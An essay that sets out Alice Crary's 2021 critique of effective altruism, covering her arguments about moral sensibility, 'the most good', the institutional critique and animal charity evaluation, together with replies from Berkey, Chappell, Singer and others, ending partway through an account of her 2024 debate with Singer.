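# Alice Crary's "Against 'Effective Altruism'" and the replies to it

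## The essay, its target and the criticism it started from

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of finding the ways of helping others that do the most good and acting on them, and also the movement that has grown up around that project. The American philosopher Alice Crary attacked both in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary 2021), published in the journal *Radical Philosophy* in the summer of 2021. She argued that EA rests on a mistaken picture of how people come to know what matters morally, and that it has flourished mainly because it suits an economic order that causes some of the suffering EA tries to relieve. She did not doubt the sincerity of its followers. Two philosophers sympathetic to EA, Richard Yetter Chappell and Peter Singer, reject her argument. Most of the replies came after the essay reappeared in a book in 2023.

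### What effective altruists do

EA began at Oxford, where two graduate students, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, committed to giving away most of their future earnings. According to Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, Ord would keep £18,000 a year and MacAskill £20,000. They then had to work out where the money should go, which led in 2009 to Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income. In 2011 MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Other organisations, such as GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators, assess charities and recommend the ones they judge most effective.

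Much of the moral argument comes from Singer's 1972 paper *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Someone who walks past a drowning child to keep their clothes clean does something terrible. Singer asks why it should be any different to let a child die thousands of miles away when giving up a luxury would save them. If distance doesn't matter morally, comfortable people owe strangers far more than they usually think.

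That argument is a reason to give, but it doesn't show what to give to. To compare options, MacAskill uses quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. In Srinivasan's example, a year with AIDS counts as 0.5 without antiretroviral drugs and 0.9 with them. If the drugs improve five years of a patient's life and then add five more, the gain is 0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 QALYs. A year of blindness counts as 0.4, so curing a blind 20-year-old who lives to 70 gains 0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs, more than four times as many. The weights are less certain than the arithmetic, because they depend on who is asked. Dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39.

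Effective altruists often rely on randomised controlled trials (RCTs) to find out whether a programme causes an improvement. In these trials, researchers randomly choose who receives an intervention and compare them with those who do not. Effective altruists also ask what would have happened anyway. This reasoning led to the movement's most notorious advice, earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. MacAskill reckoned that a doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a career, but that another doctor would otherwise have saved most of them. He reckoned that a financier who gave $50,000 a year for 40 years to a charity supplying anti-malarial bed nets could expect to save about 580 lives, and that the charity would not otherwise have received the money. By 2015 MacAskill had stopped recommending jobs in the parts of banking that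 he thought did direct harm.

All this sounds like consequentialism, the view that what is right depends on which option has the best consequences. (Utilitarianism is the version that counts only well-being.) Chappell denies that EA depends on consequentialism. He says it requires only beneficentrism, his term for the view that promoting general welfare should be among one's central life projects, whatever else morality requires. Someone who believes in rights or special duties to family can accept that. The Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan had argued similarly before Crary wrote. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), he granted that many effective altruists are utilitarians, but pointed out that Singer's drowning-child argument starts from one widely shared intuition and requires only consistency. It does not assume that everyone's well-being must matter equally to us.

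Crary thinks the question can be set aside. She is a little unfair to McMahan, quoting the words "independent of any theoretical commitments" as a claim about EA and calling it false. McMahan was describing only the particular arguments that Singer and others had offered, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend. But her reason for setting the question aside still holds. She wants to attack the assumption that in making moral judgements one can stand back from every particular standpoint, taking what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, and from there rank options by how much good they do. If talk of "the most good" is confused, then a charity ranking that relies on it is undermined whether or not the people who compiled it are consequentialists. So Chappell's denial, even if correct, does not by itself answer her.

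### From a meeting in Miami to a book

The essay grew out of complaints by animal advocates. In February 2020, managers of animal sanctuaries, vegan educators and campaigners against factory farming discussed money at a meeting in Miami held by the Brooks Institute for Animal Law and Policy. Crary (2020) recalls in *Letter to a Young Philosopher* that they said giving on EA's principles had cost them significant funding, or that the threat of losing it had pushed them into programmes at odds with their missions. Someone suggested an edited volume, and someone else suggested that each contributor write a letter, as if to an effective altruist, explaining what was wrong.

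Crary presented part of the essay, then written as a letter, in a talk for Oxford Public Philosophy on 11 June 2020, under a title advising a young philosopher not to become an effective altruist. The full essay, no longer a letter, came out in issue 2.10 of *Radical Philosophy* in summer 2021. The choice of journal was pointed, since Singer had told an interviewer that his commitment to EA came partly from his impatience, as a student, with an Oxford Marxist group called Radical Philosophy, which he thought had no impact. Some of the group's members later founded the journal, and Crary replied in a note that Singer's own impact had been large and mostly damaging.

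A volume of the kind proposed in Miami appeared in 2023 as *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, which Crary edited with the animal ethics writers Carol Adams and Lori Gruen. It includes a version of the essay, chapters by activists and a foreword by Srinivasan. One reviewer, in *The good it promises, the harm it does*, noted that the contributors criticize the animal side of EA, but that nearly all their worries, if they apply at all, would apply equally to the human side.

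This history is one reason a general attack on a moral outlook spends so many pages on chickens and pigs. Another is that EA brought a great deal of new money to animal advocacy and with it, on Crary's account, the power to decide whether organisations succeed or fail. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which gave nine organisations one of its two highest ratings for 2019. At least eight of them focus on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly seek better conditions within industrial farming, while the other two aim more at changing the system. The evaluator justified concentrating on farms on the grounds that 3,400 farmed animals die for every dog or cat that shelters put down. It also explained that it had more confidence in its estimates of the short-term effects of welfare reforms than in its estimates of the long-term effects of efforts at systemic change.

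That explanation is better evidence for Crary than the count of charities. Six out of eight would be a sensible result if welfare reforms are the best use of money, and the count doesn't rule this out. But an evaluator that says it trusts the short-term numbers more is at least open to the charge of measurability bias, favouring what is easy to measure over what may matter more. The testimony from Miami is harder to weigh. It came from people whose organisations had lost out, and Crary gives no figures for the losses. But she also reports that advocates often keep quiet for fear of offending funders who admire EA. If so, we shouldn't expect a full public record.

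### The institutional critique before Crary

The charge that EA favours measurable short-term aid and neglects changes to the institutions that cause suffering was already familiar. Philosophers call it the institutional critique, and by 2018 most of the philosophical debate about EA concerned it, according to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). In *Against Effective Altruism*, a post on his blog Leiter Reports, the philosopher Brian Leiter quoted Crary's summary of the critique when her essay came out and commented that this part seemed to him the really decisive one. But in the Oxford talk, Crary had called it the best known of the criticisms and the least threatening to EA.

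"The institutional critique" is a label for several complaints that need different answers. The most concrete came from Emily Clough, who studies how charities affect public services in India. In *Effective altruism's political blind spot* (2015), she argued that RCTs tend to miss a charity's effects on the state services around it. Suppose a charity opens a good clinic near a bad government one. Its patients do better than people who cannot use it, and a trial will record the difference. But if the families most able to complain have moved to the new clinic, officials may neglect the old one, leaving those who still depend on it worse off than before. If those people also serve as the trial's comparison group, their decline will make the charity look more effective. Clough recommended looking at a wider range of evidence and supporting groups that hold governments to account.

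In *Response to 'The logic of effective altruism'*, the economist Angus Deaton (2015) raised a related worry about whole countries. He objected that technical fixes and randomised experiments leave out the politics that keeps people poor, and that aid can end up supporting oppressive regimes. McMahan explains how: when outsiders supply what a government ought to provide, its rulers can spend their domestic revenue on weapons and soldiers, and the aid may keep popular anger low enough for them to contain. Deaton also asked why the poor had such a passive role, since nobody seemed to have asked them what they wanted.

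Singer, answering Deaton and other critics in the *Boston Review*, pointed out that Deaton had written in his 2013 book that there was a strong case for aid against diseases such as HIV/AIDS and smallpox. Where the evidence was in dispute, Singer thought more and better studies should help. That seems right about whether deworming pills work, but less reassuring about Clough's problem, because more trials of the usual design would leave out the same effects.

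Srinivasan's complaint was broader and more political. MacAskill's book, she wrote, does not address the deep sources of global misery, among them debt, war, imperialism and the exploitation of labour. MacAskill takes the world as given and asks what one person can add at the margin. Yet she conceded a point that later defenders of EA would build on, that nothing in its principles stops an effective altruist from supporting an anti-capitalist revolution if that would do the most good. She doubted that anyone could calculate whether it would. MacAskill had estimated the expected value of an Oxford student's running for Parliament at £8 million, partly from the historical odds, about one in thirty, that a politically ambitious student on the same course becomes an MP. There are no such odds for a revolution, and no agreed value for the society that might follow it. As the problems get more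 political, she argued, the calculations help less and effective altruists fall back on ordinary judgement, like everyone else.

### The answer: count institutions too

McMahan had little patience with the philosophers. "I am neither a community nor a state," he wrote. He argued that individuals can decide only what they themselves will do, given what others are likely to do. One may choose to work for institutional reform, but others are not at fault for relieving poverty directly, any more than a doctor is at fault for treating the victims of a war rather than removing its causes. This argument works well against anyone who says that reform is the only acceptable use of one's efforts. It does not address cases where the treatment helps prolong the war, which is roughly what Clough and Deaton had alleged about some aid. McMahan recognized this, found their criticisms forceful and said that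 effective altruists should not ignore them.

The fullest defence is by Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania. Berkey (2017) argues in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with EA's core commitments. If the evidence suggests that working for reform would do the most good, then EA implies that people should work for reform, and Berkey allows that they might all have reason to put most of their time and money into it. A critic could insist that people should pursue reform even when it has almost no chance of success and they could certainly save lives another way. That view conflicts with EA, but Berkey thinks it is very hard to believe. Effective altruists also cannot dismiss reform just because it is unlikely to succeed, since many of them already support efforts to prevent human extinction,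 where the stakes are enormous but the chance that any one effort makes the difference may be tiny.

Berkey's argument is a strong defence of EA's principles, but it leaves open how effective altruists behave, and he admits that their public outreach tends to give a different impression from the one he defends. Some later critics therefore turned to EA's practice. Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, suggested leaving the core principles alone and examining the working assumptions of EA research, such as the assumption that each extra donation to a cause achieves less than the one before. Alexander Dietz instead argued that EA neglects obligations that belong to groups as such. Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replied that the earlier critics had a different objection, that EA was wrong about what individuals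 should do.

Jeff Sebo and Singer gave the same answer about animal advocacy in a 2018 chapter on activism, published in a volume that Gruen edited. According to Crary, they accepted that some EA work had shown measurability bias, but argued that EA, properly understood, requires its followers to consider how different tactics work together within and across social movements, drawing on history and political theory. On this view, the institutional critique is internal, because it gives effective altruists reason to apply their principles better rather than abandon them.

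How much of this Crary accepts varies slightly between her two texts. In the 2020 talk she credited such replies with "hitting their mark". In the 2021 essay she called them valid only "to some extent", and added that they never address whether causal effects are the right standard for judging a collective attempt to change a society's norms. Berkey had already raised a similar point in a footnote, where he says some critics might have in mind that EA could support the right reforms and still be unable to give proper weight to the values that make them worth supporting. An evaluator can add trade unions and protest movements to the list of things it assesses, and find better ways of estimating their effects, so Crary has to show that this would still not be enough.

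## Crary's argument that effective altruism cannot judge what does the most good

Effective altruists had answered the institutional critique by offering to assess political movements as well as bed nets. Crary replies that their own view of morality rules out the knowledge they would need to assess such movements. What follows states her argument as strongly as possible, largely in her terms.

1. EA assumes that moral reflection should proceed from the point of view of the universe, where nobody's feelings, attachments or place in society affect what they see.
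2. Values are real features of the world, but only a person with a developed sensibility can recognise them. Someone who tries to judge from no particular standpoint therefore loses the means of telling what matters.
3. To act rightly is to respond justly to the circumstances. Sometimes that means promoting other people's well-being, and sometimes it means pursuing a different end, such as giving people their due. Well-being is one end within morality and cannot serve as an outside measure of the whole, so talk of "the most good" has no clear sense.
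4. Social facts are themselves evaluative. Nobody can describe a society accurately, or judge attempts to change it, without the sensibility that EA sets aside, and better metrics will not help.
5. EA has flourished because it suits economic institutions that produce some of the suffering it addresses, and its way of thinking keeps its followers from noticing. This is moral corruption.

Crary's charge of corruption doesn't strictly follow from the rest of her argument. It explains why a mistaken view might be popular, and someone could accept the charge on economic grounds alone. Crary relies on other philosophers for much of the argument, and she cites them in 41 notes but seldom restates their reasoning.

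### The detached standpoint

The evidence that effective altruists assume a detached standpoint is strongest for Singer, who uses Sidgwick's phrase and co-wrote a book with it as the title. Crary finds the assumption more widely in how effective altruists ask donors to disregard who benefits and not to follow their passions, and in how they speak of the most good as though a single judgement could settle what that is. They may disagree about which things have value, but on her account they have already limited what a value could be, because they leave out anything that a person could notice only through involvement with others.

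Someone can be impartial between people without being detached in how she perceives their needs. A nurse deciding which patient to treat first shouldn't favour her friends, but she may need a great deal of trained sensitivity to see who is suffering most. So asking donors to be impartial is weaker evidence that effective altruism requires detachment than it looks.

Crary points out that philosophers have attacked the detached view of knowledge for decades, beginning with Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin and continuing with Stanley Cavell, Cora Diamond, John McDowell and Hilary Putnam. She does not try to refute the view herself in the essay, but she says it is by no means obvious that its defenders have the better arguments, and she suggests that ideology partly explains its hold on academic philosophy. The suggestion about ideology doesn't follow, since a disputed view can stay popular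 because many people find it convincing. Crary has shown that effective altruists cannot take the detached view for granted, but she has not shown that it is false.

### What the word "rude" can show

EA's founders trained at Oxford, and Crary thinks they overlook a group of women who did philosophy there during and after the Second World War. She names Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) groups them with Mary Midgley as the "Quartet". Foot took up moral philosophy because of the news of the concentration camps. In an interview published as *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009), she recalled thinking that morality could not be just the expression of an attitude, because then telling a Nazi that he was wrong would have no substance.

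In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) argued against the view that facts can't settle a moral question because each person decides which facts count as evidence. Her main example was the word "rude", which is evaluative because it expresses disapproval, but which can't be applied to just anything. Foot suggested that behaviour is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house. Suppose someone agrees that a guest caused this kind of offence but denies that he was rude, and then says that walking slowly up to a front door is rude, though he doesn't believe it offends anyone. He is no longer talking about rudeness. So a fact about offence can settle an evaluative question. A person could refuse to discuss manners, but if he does discuss them, he has to accept the same evidence as everybody else.

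This supports half of Crary's view, that an evaluative word can pick out something objective. The other half is that only someone with the right sensibility can follow the pattern. Foot did not argue for that. It comes from later philosophers whom Crary cites, including McDowell and Diamond. Applied to "rude", their argument might be that keeping a hat on and shoving someone can both be rude but have almost nothing in common as bodily movements, and in a synagogue a man may show disrespect by taking his hat off. Nobody could get from a list of such movements to a new case, such as an unanswered email, without understanding what respect is and why a slight hurts, so people who ignore how others feel will miss the pattern. Foot came close to this at the end of her paper, where she compared moral discussion to literary criticism and wrote that much in both depends on "experience and imagination".

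How much of this counts against EA is less clear. A patient outsider might learn to recognise rudeness without minding it, so Crary needs to show that one must have the sensibility, not merely understand it. Foot's paper is also friendlier to utilitarians than Crary's use of it suggests. Foot wrote that nothing her opponents had proved ruled out the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham's view that moral words have meaning only in connection with the principle of utility. She herself insisted that they have some connection with harm and benefit, which effective altruists would happily accept.

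### The objection effective altruists answered

Philosophers who criticized EA's detachment before Crary usually cited Bernard Williams. In the 1970s and 1980s, Williams argued that looking at one's life from an Archimedean point, outside everything one cares about, requires abstracting from one's closest relationships and projects, and that this threatens one's integrity. According to Crary, effective altruists and their defenders, including Berkey, McMahan and Singer, took him to mean that people should protect their integrity even if they do wrong as a result, and dismissed this view as self-indulgent.

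Crary thinks effective altruists answered the wrong objection. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave a lucrative job, and stop donating most of her salary, to look after her dying father. On the usual reading of Williams, judging this from the point of view of the universe may demand too much of her. Crary objects that she would judge it badly. Being his daughter lets her see what he needs from her and what she owes him, so she has less to go on if she sets that standpoint aside. Crary adds that people who try to judge from no particular standpoint tend to bring in whatever moral position they already favour, and would then mistake their own opinions for an impartial finding.

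Crary doesn't blame effective altruists much for missing the better objection. She had told her Oxford audience that the usual reading of Williams was "textually reasonable", and in the essay she admitted that it is hard to find an earlier critic of EA who stated the better objection precisely.

### Benevolence and "the most good"

Crary denies that we can add up what matters, even after we have used sensibility to see it. Her reason comes from Foot's later paper *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985). Foot had come to think about ethics through particular virtues and vices, and she told Voorhoeve that she "couldn't get [her] feet on the ground" with ideas like the best state of affairs.

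Two cases from Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* help explain what she had in mind. In both, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide. In the first case, the driver learns of a sixth person in danger elsewhere and must leave that person to die in order to reach the five. In the second, the sixth person is trapped on the narrow road ahead, and the driver could reach the five only by running him over. Foot thinks the driver may go on in the first case but must stop in the second, although the numbers are the same.

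A consequentialist will say that the driver who stops has chosen the worse outcome. Foot denied that we have to describe it that way. Benevolence is a virtue that aims at other people's good, so morality has a place for the thought that one outcome is better for people than another. But justice is also a virtue, and it limits what benevolence may do. Foot held that where justice forbids an action, we cannot ask whether the total outcome, including the action, would have been better. Helping people is one moral aim among others, and we cannot use it as a standard outside morality to judge the rest. Applying this to EA, Crary argues that if the circumstances call for giving people their due instead of improving their well-being, the result of doing so is not morally worse. It is "morally best", and there is no room for EA's talk of the most good.

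Crary goes further than Foot did. At the end of the 1985 paper, Foot suggested that her readers get used to finding "simply a blank" in the place of an overall best outcome, whereas Crary takes the best outcome to be whatever results from acting rightly. If "best" means only that, it can't help anyone decide how to act. Foot had also grown more careful. In a 1983 version of the paper, she wrote that "good state of affairs" has no meaning when we apply it to a wrongful act together with its consequences. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, noticed that she cut this claim from the later version, though he thought her position was much the same. He was not convinced by it, because people facing a hard choice often say that violating someone's rights would produce better results, and we understand them whether or not they are consequentialists.

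The comparisons Foot allowed matter more for charity. In a passage Scheffler quotes, she considers whether to ride out to rescue a small or a large number of people, and says that benevolence favors saving the larger number. A donor choosing between two honest health charities seems to be in much the same position. Neither choice would violate anyone's rights, and it makes sense to ask which charity would help more. So Foot's argument doesn't make all of EA's comparisons meaningless. Crary grants that it is often right to aim at improving other people's welfare, but she denies that a detached observer can tell when. She says this takes a capacity for engaged social thought that EA disavows.

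### Judging attempts to change a society

Crary calls this combination of the philosophical and institutional objections the composite critique, and said in the Oxford talk that she thought it the most important of her criticisms. It depends on the idea that social facts are evaluative. She cites Peter Winch's *The Idea of a Social Science* for the classic argument, which starts from actions. Suppose a man hands an official an envelope of cash. He may be paying a fine, repaying a loan or offering a bribe, and we couldn't tell which from a film of his movements. What he is doing depends on rules and expectations that people can follow or break. Because practices and institutions consist of actions like his, Crary concludes that nobody can properly understand them from an evaluatively neutral position.

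Crary also makes a political argument, drawing on feminist, anti-racist and anti-colonial writers who have described societies that look free and equal only to the people who do well in them. On this view, people can see what is wrong only if they start from an appreciation of what the others suffer. An evaluator who insists on neutrality will therefore tend to miss injustice, and Crary writes that EA's insistence on neutrality starts to look like a refusal to listen. For the same reason, she doubts that EA's efforts to become more diverse will achieve much. Effective altruists can recruit people who hold these views, but they could not accept what the newcomers most want to say without giving up their own principles.

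Crary makes this argument in reply to Sebo and Singer, who had proposed that EA use history and political theory to assess social movements. The movements that interest her try to change a society's norms, and she denies that their effects obey merely causal laws. If a campaign persuades people that a pig is a fellow creature and not a product, for example, they will count things as harms that they did not count before. An evaluator who fixed the measure of success in advance would already have taken a side, probably that of existing opinion. On her account, effective altruists prefer short-term results and concentrate on simple interventions because their picture of morality seems plausible only in those cases. They cannot correct their measurability bias while they keep that picture.

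This part of Crary's case relies more on other people's work than any other. She gives the argument about actions in a few sentences, then cites Theodor Adorno and others on sociology, Veena Das on anthropology, Axel Honneth on critical theory and Charles Mills on race for further support, without setting out their arguments. Some of this literature may support only a weaker conclusion. She describes anthropologists as debating the need for ethnography "alongside" quantitative methods, and anyone who thinks both are necessary could tell an evaluator to spend a year in the villages and then calculate the results.

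### Animal Charity Evaluators' list for 2019

By Crary's count, six of the eight farmed-animal groups on the evaluator's 2019 list mainly seek welfare reforms. An institutional critic would blame the metrics for this, but according to the composite critique, the problem is that the people who use the metrics have no way of valuing a change in how a society regards animals. Crary says that such evaluators underrate vegan groups in Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the United States, which work through churches, markets and fairs instead of handing out leaflets. She says they also underrate animal sanctuaries and activists in the Global South who resist the spread of factory farms. Her claim is hard to check because she names no group that an evaluator marked down.

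The ratings affect where donors give. Animal Charity Evaluators (2020) estimated that it had influenced $6.3 million in donations in 2018, significantly more in 2019, and over $26 million since 2014. This partly supports Crary's description of such evaluators as "king-makers", though it doesn't show that anyone else lost funding.

The list supports her argument less clearly than the count suggests. In announcing it, Animal Charity Evaluators (2019) praised the Federation of Indian Animal Protection Organisations, one of the six, for encouraging food companies to offer more vegan products and for training activists, but didn't mention welfare reforms. Without the federation, five of the eight remain, which is still a majority. The Good Food Institute, which Crary counts among the groups aiming more at structural change, promotes substitutes that can compete with meat, which is hardly an anti-capitalist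 strategy. But the Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues to win legal personhood for animals such as apes and elephants, lost its recommendation that December. The evaluator's announcement gave no reason, though such lawsuits are a good example of the kind of effort that Crary thinks EA cannot assess.

How the evaluator reached its decisions is more awkward for her. A reader complained under the announcement that another group, Mercy For Animals, seemed to have scored better than the Indian federation, yet only the federation got a recommendation. The director of research at Animal Charity Evaluators replied that they had no formula for weighing the criteria, and that staff, leadership and board talked the cases over and aimed for unanimity. They had also dropped a group called ProVeg, after former employees reported problems with its workplace culture and a staff survey did nothing to ease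 their concerns. That is a lot of engaged judgement for people who are supposed to have disavowed it. Crary could reply that they were still using it to rank groups by how much good they do. But then the fault may lie in how they describe their work and not in which groups they choose. (They have since simplified the ranking: Animal Charity Evaluators (2023), in *Announcing Our 2023 Charity Recommendations*, replaced the two ratings with one.)

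### Moral corruption

Crary believes EA is confused, and she thinks it still attracts so many clever and generous people because it fits the economic institutions they already live by. She points to its language of efficiency, to earning to give, and to Singer's praise of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett as "the greatest effective altruists in human history". She says effective altruists do not ask how their donors came to have so much money to spare. She thinks the wealth of the global North depends on treating nature, animals, women's reproductive labour and the care work of marginalised people as free resources. If she is right, some of the people EA helps are poor for the same reasons that its donors are rich, and describing the two groups as beneficiaries and benefactors hides that connection.

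Crary takes the term "moral corruption" from Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change. Gardiner means a corruption of the way people think and talk that prevents them from seeing a problem properly. People are most prone to it when the problem is urgent, when it comes from institutions they take part in, and when a clear-sighted response would demand a lot of them. They can succumb to it in good faith, so Crary can call EA "a textbook case" and still describe many of its followers as sincerely dedicated.

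Crary argues for little of this in the essay. She takes the account of global wealth from ecofeminists, ecological Marxists and other theorists, whose view she calls "plausible and well-grounded". Her own claim is that EA owes its success to its fit with capitalism, and she supports it with what effective altruists say and do rather than with evidence about why people join. The explanation is believable, but an idea can suit rich people and still be right, so the charge counts against EA only if there are other reasons to think it misses something important.

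Crary uses factory farming to try to show what effective altruism misses. Besides tormenting animals, industrial farms pollute the air and water of neighbours who are often already poor. They produce about 15 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and they use so many antibiotics that resistant bacteria spread. In the United States, slaughterhouse workers, many of them Latin American immigrants and African American men, fell ill and died at disproportionate rates when plants stayed open during the COVID-19 pandemic. Crary traces all these harms to the protection of meat companies' profits, which a campaigner for better treatment of the animals may not challenge. The example is powerful, but a consequentialist could count nearly all of these harms, so it supports broadening effective altruism more than it supports giving up the comparison of consequences.

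Crary sees no reason to doubt that the welfare reforms EA groups favour can reduce the pain of many farmed animals, and she concedes that they might even hasten the end of the industrial system. But she thinks they might also help the system last by affirming its principles, or lead to something worse. She is certain only that effective altruists don't properly consider the economic forces that sustain factory farms, so any larger success would be accidental. She advises people who want to close the farms to work from an understanding of those forces. She doesn't explain how they could tell whether they were succeeding, which seems to be a question about effects.

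## The replies of Chappell, Singer and Pettigrew

Chappell replies mainly to the 2023 book, which includes a version of Crary's essay, and to two pieces Crary wrote with her co-editors, Adams and Gruen: the book's introduction and a post for Oxford University Press's blog. The editors put some of Crary's claims more crudely than she had alone, and much of Chappell's response addresses the cruder versions.

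### A modest claim and a dilemma

In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) tries to defend only a minimal view, beneficentrism, which he also calls "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". It doesn't require people to give everything away, and it allows them to pursue other projects and to hold that some careers are wrong however much one donates from them. He adds only that when people do spend effort or money on helping others, they should generally try to do more good rather than less. In his view, a donor who picks a good charity over a better one makes a mistake but doesn't deserve blame.

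Some critics say they object to the movement as it exists. Chappell thinks the accuracy of their description is a sociological question of limited philosophical interest, and he asks instead whether some version of the project is worth pursuing. That is a sensible question for someone deciding how to live, but it leaves out much of Crary's case, because her charge of moral corruption is about why the actual movement has been so successful.

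Chappell poses a dilemma for anyone who says that EA cannot recognise the need for systemic change. If the critic's total evidence supports the view that working for such change is a better bet, in expectation, than the safer alternatives, then EA's principles favour working for it. If the evidence doesn't support that view, the critic has no basis for preferring such work. Berkey had already made the first half of this argument. Chappell adds the second half and a broad account of evidence, on which "any epistemic reason can count". On this account, randomised trials are especially strong evidence, but someone who thinks that civil rights activism greatly improved society can cite that history in favour of similar activism now. The editors had written in their blog post that EA's metrics can't quantify "historically sedimented structural injustices". Chappell replies that effective altruists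 already make rough estimates of how bad human extinction would be, and he asks why the harms of racism should be any harder to estimate.

Chappell also rightly objects to an inference the editors make. They wrote that EA supports some of the social structures that cause suffering, "thereby" undermining its efforts to do the most good. Chappell points out that even the best structures, such as democracy, probably cause some suffering, and that a flawed one may be too costly or risky to replace. Crary was more careful in her own essay, where she allowed that welfare reforms might prolong factory farming or might hasten its end.

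### Widows, mosquito nets and a common scale

Crary gave a good test of the dilemma in her 2024 debate with Singer, transcribed in Open to Debate's *Does the Effective Altruism Movement Get Giving Right?* She described women campaigning against laws that strip them of their family's property after a divorce or a husband's death and leave them in extreme poverty. She said EA lacks the methods to measure how effective such a campaign is.

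Chappell could answer that a rough estimate is possible. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the campaign costs $500,000 and has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and that for ten years a new law would let 20,000 women a year keep their homes. The expected result is 0.1 × 200,000 = 20,000 homes kept, at $25 each. All these figures are disputable, but similar campaigns in other countries would give some guide to them. So the dilemma is a good answer to the complaint that this kind of work is hard to measure.

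The difficulty comes when a donor compares the campaign with something else. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the mosquito nets it funded in 2022–2024 saved a life for about $5,500 on average. On the invented figures, the campaign would keep 220 women in their homes for the same money. The donor can't determine whether that is better than saving a child's life by learning more about courts or mosquitoes. Someone has to decide how much a home counts against a life, and Crary denies that anyone can do so from no particular standpoint.

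Another example in Chappell's paper avoids this problem. If a charity can educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh for the same cost, he argues, then choosing South Sudan abandons 900 more children. Both options offer schooling, so it is natural to prefer the larger number, and Foot, who favoured rescuing the larger of two groups, might well have agreed. Judging which is the "better bet" between homes and lives requires a common scale, and the dilemma assumes that there is one. Crary could therefore reject the second half of the dilemma and back the women because justice calls for it, without believing that this will produce more good overall.

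Chappell suggests that people might first meet their special obligations to resist injustice close to home, provided these are limited, and then pursue EA with what is left. This might satisfy an American who feels a particular duty to oppose American racism. It is less helpful in the case of widows in a distant country, because they are no closer to the donor than the children with malaria are.

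Still, a donor who can make only one donation has to choose. Chappell could restate the dilemma without mentioning expected welfare: either the donor has more reason to support the campaign or she doesn't. The donor would have to compare the two options, but she wouldn't need to be detached, and someone with all the sensibility Crary could wish for might make the comparison. She could not easily turn it into a ranking for strangers who weigh homes and lives differently. Chong-Ming Lim makes a related objection in *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, arguing that effective altruists' claim to be open to different moral views is inconsistent with their criticisms of other charities, which people may justifiably support. If Lim is right, a list of top charities is good advice mainly for donors who accept the weights used to compile it.

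Crary also weakens her position by complaining that EA fails to capture the campaign's *effectiveness*. Better methods would help with that problem, and Chappell has an answer to it. But they would not help if her objection is that no common scale exists.

### When sensibilities conflict

In his *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, posted in May 2023, Chappell complains of the same ambiguity throughout the book. He often couldn't tell whether an author thought EA was bad at promoting welfare or thought welfare was the wrong goal. The review is much ruder than the paper and has only a few lines on Crary's theory of moral knowledge. He writes that, on her view, only people with a "developed sensibility" can perceive the values in the world, and his example of what they might perceive is "that EA funders should give her friends more money".

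The joke reflects a serious worry. If a critic's evidence for a moral claim is that she can see its truth and her opponents can't, they have no obvious way to check whether she sees it or merely wants it to be true. But Crary thinks values are objective, so on her view someone who claims to see one may be wrong. She also accuses the other side of the same thing, since she thinks people who aim at detachment end up reading in whatever moral position they already favour.

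Chappell himself misread one contributor, the philosopher Matthew Halteman. He quoted Halteman as calling it "morally ill-advised" to spend tens of millions on technological long shots while neglecting present injustices, and dismissed this as vacuous moralizing that ignored opposing arguments. Halteman replied the next day that his sentence began "One might object that". Just before it, he had written that a reasonable person might also want to spend something on the distant risks. Chappell apologised and deleted the passage but kept his general verdict. Daniel Weltman, reviewing the book for teachers, reached a similar but milder verdict. He found that most contributors barely engage with what effective altruists have written, though he put Crary's chapter among the more philosophically substantial ones.

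Suppose a grants committee includes a nurse who has spent years on malaria wards and a lawyer who has spent years with dispossessed widows. Each has a developed sensibility, and they disagree about who should get $500,000. Crary could tell them to keep listening to each other, because either may come to see something she had missed. The book's editors recommend engaging with the voices of the oppressed both empathetically and critically, which allows that a sincere witness may be mistaken. Crary could also say that both uses of the money are good and that neither is best.

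The committee would still have to divide the money, and Crary's essay offers no procedure for doing it. They might split it evenly, vote, or let the people affected decide. When a questioner at the debate asked who should define what is effective, Singer chose the people receiving the aid. But the widows and the parents of sick children are mostly different people and may well give different answers. Writing down the weights wouldn't end the disagreement either, but it would show the nurse and the lawyer where they differ and let outsiders object to the weights. Methodical givers like Singer consider this a large advantage, and Crary's argument doesn't remove it, even if she shows that the weights can't be neutral.

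### Crary against Singer

The debate took place on 10 July 2024 for Open to Debate, an American radio programme. In her opening remarks (*Open to Debate*), Crary (2024) says that EA's failures are so great that it should be abandoned, and gives four reasons. First, she says that trials don't guarantee that a programme will work in real life, and that the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar had suggested that some programmes EA recommended might do more harm than good. Second, she says that effective altruists dismiss justice movements as ineffective when they lack the means to judge them. Third, she says that they reinforce the status quo because they rarely recommend social change, and that they spend vast sums with little accountability. Fourth, she objects to the movement's turn to longtermism. The argument about the point of view of the universe, which is central to her essay, hardly came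 up.

Singer asked what the alternative was to gathering the best available evidence. He said that a trial of bed nets can show whether fewer children die, and that researchers can also check how often people use the nets for fishing. His example of what happens without testing was the PlayPump, a merry-go-round meant to pump water while children played on it. The children got bored, and the women who fetched the water had to push it themselves, which was harder than using an ordinary pump.

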